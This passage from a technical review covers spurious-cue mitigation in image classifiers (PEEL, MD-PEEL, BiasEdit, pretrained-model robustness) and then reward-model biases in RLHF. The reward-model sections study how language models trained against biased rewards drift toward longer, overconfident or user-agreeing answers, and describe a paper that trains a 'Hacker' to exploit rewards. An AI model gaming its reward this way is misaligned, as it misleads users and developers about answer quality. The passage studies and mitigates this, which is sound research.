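1. Propose candidate edits, such as replacing the background, removing an overlay or changing the colours.
2. Apply each to held-out images. An automatic validator rejects results in which the object seems to have changed.
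3. Measure how far each edit moves the model's log-odds on average, and keep those that move it significantly more than harmless edits such as flipping or cropping. Then audit 50 accepted images for each surviving edit, and drop the edit if the share with a damaged core could plausibly exceed 15%.
4. Add the surviving edits to the bank and retrain on images with all the banked edits applied at random. An extra consistency term penalises the network when its predictions for the original and the edited image differ.

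PEEL stops when no remaining candidate moves the log-odds more than the harmless edits do. In the additive model, an edit's average effect on the log-odds is proportional to the salience of its cue, so ranking edits by that effect finds the strongest cues first. On the four-cue cats and dogs, PEEL found all four cues in every run, almost always from strongest to weakest, and reached 71.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 70.9% from randomising the four known cues. In the version with eight marks, PEEL found all eight cues, while a test based on changed predictions found none in three of five runs.

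On UrbanCars, swapping the background moved the log-odds by about 5.0 and swapping the object by about 4.5, while no harmless edit moved them by more than 1.8. PEEL covered both cues in the first round. Afterwards, swapping the background changed 1.0% of predictions, down from 22.9%, and swapping the object changed 0.3%, down from 18.0%. Accuracy was 97.3% in distribution and about 98% when both cues were wrong. With Alavi's rebuilt images and training schedule, the car alone is evidently enough for accuracy far above the 90% that Last Layer Ensemble suggested.

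The test was easy because the candidate edits already included the ones that undo each benchmark's cues. The others were harmless edits and one deliberately bad edit that replaced the core object. PEEL had to distinguish between these edits, but it didn't have to discover the cues. Selecting edits still helped. On Waterbirds-2S, the bird photographs with a background cue and a watermark cue, PEEL reached 98.2% on the worst group, compared with 76.3% for edits applied at random from the same library.

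### Proposing edits from the model's mistakes

Alavi's second version, MD-PEEL (mistake-driven PEEL), generates its own candidates. For each class, it compares up to 200 held-out images that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong with the 500 training images that the model classifies most confidently. A vision-language model captions both sets, and CLIP measures which concepts are more common in one than in the other. A language model turns these differences into hypotheses, keeping those about the setting and discarding those about the object itself. Each remaining hypothesis leads to two edits, one that removes the suspected cue from the confidently classified images and one that adds it to the held-out images.

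For urban cars, the leading hypotheses were that the difficult pictures showed "rural landscapes" and "animals", which are the two misleading cues. In one run on Waterbirds-2S, the first round found only the background, and worst-group accuracy rose to 93.5%. The second round found the watermark, after the background no longer mattered, and covering it raised accuracy to 98.1%. ShortcutProbe had barely improved on ERM on this dataset, where only six held-out images per class were misclassified. MD-PEEL also uses images that the model classifies correctly by a small margin, and the misleading cues were more common among these images than among those it classified confidently.

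When MD-PEEL could choose from the benchmarks' exact edits, it did about as well as PEEL with its hand-written list. But the language model only had to match each hypothesis to one of three known operations, and this matching accounted for most of the selection. The statistical test rejected none of the 89 first-round hypotheses it could test. When Alavi later ran the test on 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one forest with another, it wrongly confirmed 10. Requiring an edit to beat a placebo removed these false positives without changing which edits MD-PEEL finally used.

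Finding the cues is not always necessary. In a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Alavi used 12 kinds of rewriting that preserve the label. Training on all 12 scored 64.7% on a challenge set designed to expose shortcuts, compared with 62.8% for selecting among them with MD-PEEL and 59.0% for standard training.

### Exact edits and generated edits

Exact edits are possible only because the designers of these benchmarks assembled the images from separate parts. For ordinary photographs, an image generator has to make the edit. Alavi used one that finds the object and repaints only the rest of the image, following a written instruction. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

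| Test set | ERM | PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2S | 66.5% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | None exist | None exist | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | None exist | None exist | 73.2% | 80.1% |
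| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | None exist | None exist | 46.5% | 44.1% |

Generated edits beat standard training on five of the six test sets, but they fall 13 to 22 points short of exact edits wherever both exist. The generator altered the bird or the car in at most 0.3% of the edited training images. It more often failed to change the cue. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the type of background, although some edits, such as adding a sailboat, were not meant to.

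An ineffective edit leaves the cue partly informative, as does editing only some of the images. For example, if the edits flip a background of strength 0.95 in 20% of images instead of 50%, the background keeps a salience of 1.2.

Some cues were much harder to edit than others. In a pilot study, none of three generators added or removed a watermark in more than 9% of attempts. On UrbanCars, the generator changed the second object only when it repainted the whole area behind the car. Results there ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% across runs.

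MD-PEEL failed at the editing stage on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the cue. It correctly flagged gender as a possible cue, but in 11 of the 33 audited edits the hair colour or the person seemed to have changed, so the audit rejected the edit. One run continued with "beard" and an irrelevant hypothesis about sports stadiums, and the other two kept no edits and returned the original model.

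The many-to-many split of Spawrious is the most encouraging case. Its training data contain no bulldogs in the mountains, which made reweighting nearly useless, but editing can create such images. MD-PEEL's worst-group accuracy is still low, at 46.5%, though it is slightly higher than the best result with group labels. Two of the four hypotheses it kept were about backgrounds, and the other two about whether the dog was running or standing.

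### False accepts

A false accept is an edit that changes the core feature but passes the validator and keeps the old label. For example, a generator meant to replace the field behind a truck might also turn the truck into a sedan. The training set would then contain a sedan labeled "country car".

False accepts lower the core feature's reliability in training. If the core has a reliability of p and a share δ of the edited images are false accepts, its new reliability is

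p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

The predictor is right on every flip group as long as the core still outweighs all the uncovered cues together. Solving for δ gives Alavi's tolerance, the rate that false accepts must stay below:

δ* = (p − σ(R)) ÷ (2p − 1)

Here R is the total salience of the uncovered cues, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)) converts it back into a reliability. With a core of reliability 0.9 and one uncovered cue of strength 0.8, σ(R) is 0.8 and the tolerance is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. At that rate, the core's reliability falls to 0.8, the same as the cue's. If every cue is covered, σ(R) is 0.5 and the tolerance is 50%. If a cue of strength 0.95 is uncovered, the tolerance is negative, which means the predictor fails even with perfect edits.

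Unequal classes reduce the tolerance because the prior odds are against the rarer class. If that class makes up a share π of the data, R increases by log((1 − π)/π). With 21% waterbirds, the fully covered predictor in this example tolerates about 14% false accepts instead of 50%.

In theory, when the core and the uncovered cues are right in every genuine training image, even one false accept can make the max-margin classifier ignore the core entirely, because only the uncovered cues fit all the data. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Either regularisation or a genuine image in which an uncovered cue is wrong prevents this total collapse.

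Automatic validators can wrongly accept far more edits than these tolerances allow. In Alavi's pilot study, a popular text-guided editor without object protection altered the bird or car in at least three quarters of its edits. Among the edits that a vision-language model then accepted, 38% on Waterbirds-2S, 64% on Waterbirds and 81% on UrbanCars had an altered object. Alavi also trained a network to generate edits that would fool the classifier. The network learned to paint over the object, CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of those edits, and the resulting classifiers did not outperform ERM by more than the variation between runs.

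### Where deep networks depart from the theory

With the cats and dogs and all four cues covered, worst-group accuracy fell gradually, from 73.3% with no false accepts to 54.7% when 30% of the edits were false accepts. The theory predicts no loss until half of the edits are false accepts. The animals probably vary too much in how recognisable they are for a single threshold to apply.

On Waterbirds-2S, accuracy dropped more sharply, but earlier than Alavi had predicted. With only the background covered, Alavi predicted a tolerance of 10% false accepts, but worst-group accuracy had already fallen from 93.4% to 63.4% at 5%. Alavi then added the correction for unequal classes, which lowers the predicted tolerance from 10% to 3% with only the background covered and from 50% to 21% with both cues covered. The corrected values match the rates at which accuracy dropped, but Alavi derived the correction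 after seeing the failure, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

A tolerance of 3% is also hard to verify. An audit of 50 images that finds no damaged birds shows only that the damage rate is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 3% takes about 100 images with no failures. The audit is still worth doing, since skipping it let the object-replacing edit into the bank and lowered PEEL's worst-group accuracy from 98.2% to 85.6% on Waterbirds-2S and from 71.3% to 60.8% on the cats and dogs.

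The consistency term made false accepts more harmful. At a false-accept rate of 10% on Waterbirds-2S, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it. When an edit has replaced a waterbird with a landbird, the term trains the network to give both pictures the same answer, and so to ignore the bird. Training until the network fits every image increased the damage on Waterbirds-2S when only the background was covered, but on the cats and dogs it did so for only one partial cover.

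Alavi also derived an upper limit on a trained model's error that applies to any architecture. Apart from allowances for sampling error, it is

error on edited images ≤ error on ordinary images + (share of accepted edits that change the prediction) ÷ (1 − false-accept rate)

using the edit type for which the last term is largest. The limit held in every test but was loose, at 8% to 9% on Waterbirds-2S when the measured error was below 2%. It assumes that the validator doesn't favour particular kinds of image, and it covers images with one edit at a time. It therefore says nothing about images in which several cues are wrong together.

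### Editing faces with two cues

*BiasEdit* detects cues from the training data without using a model's mistakes. A vision-language model lists keywords for each image. Among the keywords that make a class more likely, the method selects the one with the highest mutual information with that class. A text-guided editor then makes two new images from each original. In one it changes the cue and keeps the label, for example by turning a young woman into a young man. In the other it changes the core feature and updates the label to match, turning the young woman into an old woman with the label "old". The classifier trains on the originals and both sets of edits.

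The two-cue test uses the rebuilt CelebA mentioned earlier, in which gender and age are both cues to whether a face is smiling. The method identified both cues: its top two keywords were "female" and "young" for smiling faces, and "male" and "middle-aged" for the rest. Worst-group accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 46.9% for standard training and 53.8% for the best competing method, and in-distribution accuracy barely changed. The gain is substantial, but the model still misclassifies more than a third of the worst group. The results don't include separate gaps for gender and age, so the improvement could have come mostly from one of them.

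Incomplete editing probably accounts for part of the remaining error. If every edit worked perfectly, the cue would agree with the label only in the originals, about a third of the training set, and the model would learn to associate the cue with the opposite label. But in a single-cue test on faces labelled young or old, a model trained with the edits still followed gender in the usual direction, with 98.9% accuracy when gender agreed with the label and 62.5% when it didn't. Another possible reason is that edited images may carry faint traces of the editor, and a network that can recognise these traces could keep using gender in unedited photographs, including the test images.

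Editing the original photographs worked better than generating new ones. On the young/old task, the average of the accuracies with and without agreement between the cue and the label was 68.6% with standard training and 80.7% with edited images. Adding images generated from written captions lowered the average to 62.0%. The captions left out details such as pose and camera angle, so the new faces differed from the originals in more than the cue.

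## Large pretrained models and reward models

The methods so far change how a network learns from one dataset. Another approach starts from a model pretrained on a much larger and more varied dataset, in which any single cue might be less reliable. On ImageNet, scale and broad pretraining both reduced reliance on the watermark cue, but neither eliminated it, and some pretrained models relied more on the background.

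### The watermark test by model family

In 2023, Li and colleagues ran their watermark test on a wide range of models, including large pretrained ones. The table shows how the watermark changed accuracy overall and on cartons, with ResNet-50 for comparison.

| Network | Training images | Change in overall accuracy | Change in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 points | +40 points |
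| RegNet-32gf | ImageNet | −14.1 | +32 |
| RegNet-32gf, SEER | ImageNet and 1 billion from Instagram | −6.5 | +18 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | CLIP's original web collection | −4.4 | +12 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | LAION, 400 million | −4.9 | +12 |
| ViT-H/14, CLIP | LAION, 2 billion | −3.6 | +16 |
| ViT-H/14, masked autoencoder | ImageNet | −3.5 | +30 |
| ViT-H/14, SWAG | ImageNet and 3.6 billion from Instagram | −3.1 | +18 |

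The largest networks lost only 3 to 5 points overall. Extra data wasn't necessary for this, since the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, was trained only on ImageNet and lost 3.5 points. Extra data seems to matter more for the link between watermarks and cartons. Among networks without training aimed at the watermark, those trained only on ImageNet gained 22 to 52 points on cartons, while those trained on more data gained 6 to 24 (one carton image is worth two points).

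These CLIP models need a separate explanation because they were not trained on ImageNet. They classify a picture by matching it to written class names. Li and colleagues found carton pictures with similar watermarks in LAION, a public collection of web images, and suggest that CLIP learned the cue from them. The evidence only partly supports this explanation. Adding the watermark to carton images raised the probability of "carton" by 12 to 14 points in the two models trained on LAION and by less than 2 points in the model trained on CLIP's original collection, but accuracy on cartons rose by at least 12 points in all three. Retraining CLIP on LAION without the watermarked cartons would test the explanation directly.

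### Texture and background

Li and colleagues also tested pretrained models on images repainted in the style of paintings and on images with random backgrounds. They concluded that many of these models reduce reliance on some cues and increase reliance on others. In the table, "standard" means supervised training on ImageNet alone. Accuracy on repainted images is ordinary accuracy minus the texture loss.

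| Network and training | Loss from watermark | Loss from repainted texture | Accuracy on repainted images | Loss from random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, standard | 8.7 | 57.2 | 18.8% | 6.9 |
| ViT-B/32, average of fine-tuned CLIP models | 6.5 | 59.6 | 21.4% | 7.2 |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 6.7 | 62.6 | 18.5% | 5.4 |
| ViT-B/16, SWAG, new final layer only | 7.8 | 67.3 | 14.6% | 10.4 |
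| ViT-B/16, SWAG, fully fine-tuned | 5.4 | 67.0 | 18.3% | 4.4 |
| ViT-L/16, standard | 6.1 | 61.4 | 18.2% | 6.5 |
| ViT-L/16, SWAG, fully fine-tuned | 3.2 | 63.5 | 24.6% | 2.9 |

Some of the apparent amplification comes from how the losses are calculated. The averaged CLIP models and the large SWAG model are more accurate than the standard network on the repainted images. Their texture losses are larger only because their accuracy improved even more on ordinary images.

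The smaller SWAG model with only a new final layer showed the clearest increase in reliance, as its background loss nearly doubled. Fine-tuning the whole network brought that loss below the standard network's. How a developer adapts a pretrained model can therefore matter as much as the pretraining.

Broad pretraining helped most on the second texture test, which uses artistic renderings. Standard ViT-L lost 53.2 points there, while CLIP lost only 6.3, probably because web collections contain many such renderings. Methods aimed at known cues also help large models. When Li and colleagues added Last Layer Ensemble to a large masked autoencoder, its watermark loss fell from 4.4 to 1.7 points, its texture loss from 62.5 to 56.3, and its background loss from 3.5 to 2.8.

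### Vision-language models

Newer vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 distinct spurious patterns in real-world images and found that even the best models often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved accuracy on patterns absent from the fine-tuning data but reduced overall performance somewhat. This result is more encouraging than Alavi's eight-mark experiment, in which a network that learned to ignore four marks did not learn to ignore the other four. However, the 15 models are now more than a year old.

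*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a method intended to remove associations between objects and backgrounds after training. Everyday photographs tend to show objects in characteristic settings, so a model may rely on the setting even when the object is absent or hard to see.

Testing many cues across many images is different from testing several misleading cues in one image, which was by far the hardest case on UrbanCars. Direct evidence on that case still comes mainly from image classifiers, and pretraining did not solve the problem for them. In Alavi's Waterbirds-2S experiment, the ImageNet-pretrained network misclassified a third of the birds when the background and the watermark were both misleading.

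### How reward models pick up cues

Reward models have the same problem with text. To train a language model on human preferences, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that

probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The core feature is the quality of the answer, and the cues include its length, its formatting, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with the user.

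In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) collect earlier evidence on these cues. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of the human choices. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference. Human raters also tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty. An audit found that one widely used reward model favoured triple spaces between words, though a separate language model judged this formatting to be worse.

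A cue that is right 57.1% of the time has a salience of only 0.29, a tenth that of a cue that is right 95% of the time. It can still do a lot of damage because a language model in training can change the cue, for example by making every answer longer, whereas an image classifier can't control the backgrounds it receives.

Length isn't wholly spurious either, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which two methods of removing length from the reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. An ideal reward model would therefore still value detail when it is useful.

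Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured several cues in the same five reward models:

- Length: they compared short and long correct answers to school mathematics problems with an incorrect answer. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.
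- Uncertainty: accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
- Agreement: on questions that a reward model otherwise got right, it preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.
- Position: all five models favoured some positions in a list of options over others.

### What happens when a developer penalises one cue

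Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one cue from the reward can push the language model towards another. Their equations can be used to work through a small example. Suppose the reward gives a weight of 1 each to length, confidence and quality. Each feature follows a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, and the units are standard deviations from its average there. Training maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The new average of a feature is then

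(sum over all rewarded features of weight × correlation with this feature) ÷ β

The table shows the averages after training with β = 1, assuming that quality is uncorrelated with the two cues.

| Correlation between length and confidence | Length, full reward | Length, after removing it from the reward | Confidence, full reward | Confidence, after removing length from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
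| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The weight on confidence is 1 throughout. When long answers tend to be more confident, removing the reward for length lowers both length and confidence. When long answers tend to be less confident, the reward for length keeps confidence down, and removing it lets confidence rise. As in the additive rule for images, a remaining cue can do more harm even though its weight has not increased.

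Lamparth and colleagues use "bias substitution" for any case where another spurious feature changes and true quality does not improve, even if that feature becomes weaker. In their mathematical example of harmful substitution, the second cue weakens, and the harm comes from losing the useful part of the first.

Length and confidence may be negatively correlated, because models sometimes add hedges when they are uncertain, which makes their answers longer. A length penalty would then discourage hedging.

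### The evidence for a shift

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a fixed reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the answer and trained four copies of the model at each of three values of λ.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 188 | 170 |
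| Average confidence stated by the model | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| AUROC of stated confidence as a guide to correctness | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the larger penalty, the model became slightly more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy close to their starting values, so the penalty caused the changes. Agreement with the user did not change significantly.

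The result is good evidence that correcting one cue can worsen behaviour elsewhere, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy was 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward depended more on stated confidence in the trained model's answers. Penalising length and confidence together would help test the mechanism, because accuracy should recover if optimising for confidence caused the fall. The study also used only one reward model, one language model and one set of training prompts.

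*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found the opposite pattern for length and agreement. Its method trains a "Hacker" to exploit the reward and an "Auditor" to detect the exploits. Mitigation trained only on agreement with the user cut average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens, and mitigation trained only on length cut the rate of excessive agreement from 72.4% to 42.1%. The two cues were apparently positively correlated in these answers, in which case the arithmetic above predicts that reducing one also reduces the other.

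Longer answers don't always agree with the user more. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This correlation suggests that a length penalty would increase agreement, but they did not clearly find such an increase in their training experiment.

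One experiment has shown a change from long answers to overconfident ones. The reward for confidence may have caused this change, but that is only a suggestion, as is the broader claim that correcting one cue generally makes a language model rely on another. The result on agreement and length shows that a correction can also reduce both.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually evaluate a reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a collection can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. The proof describes four starting language models that share a reward model and test set. Removing the same cue improves the answers of two models and worsens those of the other two. As the earlier table shows, the outcome depends on correlations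 in the language model's own answers, and a fixed collection from elsewhere need not share them. The proof doesn't apply if the test answers come from the starting model, since a developer could in principle reweight them to predict the result of training.

A milder version of the problem appears when results from different prompts are pooled. Huang and colleagues proposed a correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts, but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among 64 answers to the same prompt. The correlation within a prompt matters more for choosing an answer, because the competing answers all respond to the same question.

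Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, none of which reported enough to rule out a shift to another cue. Twelve found that the language model gave better answers after the correction, but did not measure the effect on a stated set of other cues. Lamparth and colleagues propose briefly training a language model with the corrected reward, or using that reward to pick the best of several answers, and then measuring length, confidence and agreement as well as quality.

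### Correcting several cues together

Fein and colleagues remove cues from a reward model's internal representation. For length, they average the representations of long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers, and use the difference as a direction, p, of length 1. The corrected representation of an answer is

h − (p · h) p

where h is the original representation. For several cues, they first make the directions perpendicular and then remove each of them. Removing the directions for length, uncertainty and position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%, the same as removing length alone. The combined correction therefore costs little accuracy, but a single accuracy figure can't show whether correcting one cue changed reliance on another.

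The length correction also did better than Huang and colleagues' method within prompts, reducing the average correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. The comparison needs independent confirmation, because the same research group developed the length correction.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the reward's weights visible by calculating it as a weighted combination of scores for behaviours listed in a rubric. When fitted to preferences that another model had produced under written principles, the reward gave a positive weight to excessive agreement, although the principles discourage it. Increasing the penalty on that behaviour made the reward less sensitive to whether users said they liked or disliked the same text. A developer can also constrain the signs of all the weights so that no undesirable behaviour on the list earns a reward. Setting the weights controls the reward directly,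 but the language model's answers can still change in ways that depend on how the behaviours are correlated.

Several methods use causal reasoning to separate quality from spurious cues. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a causal reward model on agreement, length and two other biases, using a separate dataset for each. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the representation into causal and non-causal parts. Its average reward barely varied with answer length (a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups). Adding a spurious prefix to the training answers reduced a standard reward model's accuracy on familiar data by 11.4 points, and the new method's by much less. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five style cues, including length in characters and the number of paragraphs.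 Good results on separate cues are encouraging, but UrbanCars showed that they can be a poor guide to performance when two cues are wrong together.

A reward model's bias toward agreeing with the user is harder to remove than its length bias. Fein and colleagues found that their correction could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. A user's opinion is useful evidence when the user is right, so a reward model that ignored it would lose information. To do better, the reward model has to distinguish true user claims from false ones.
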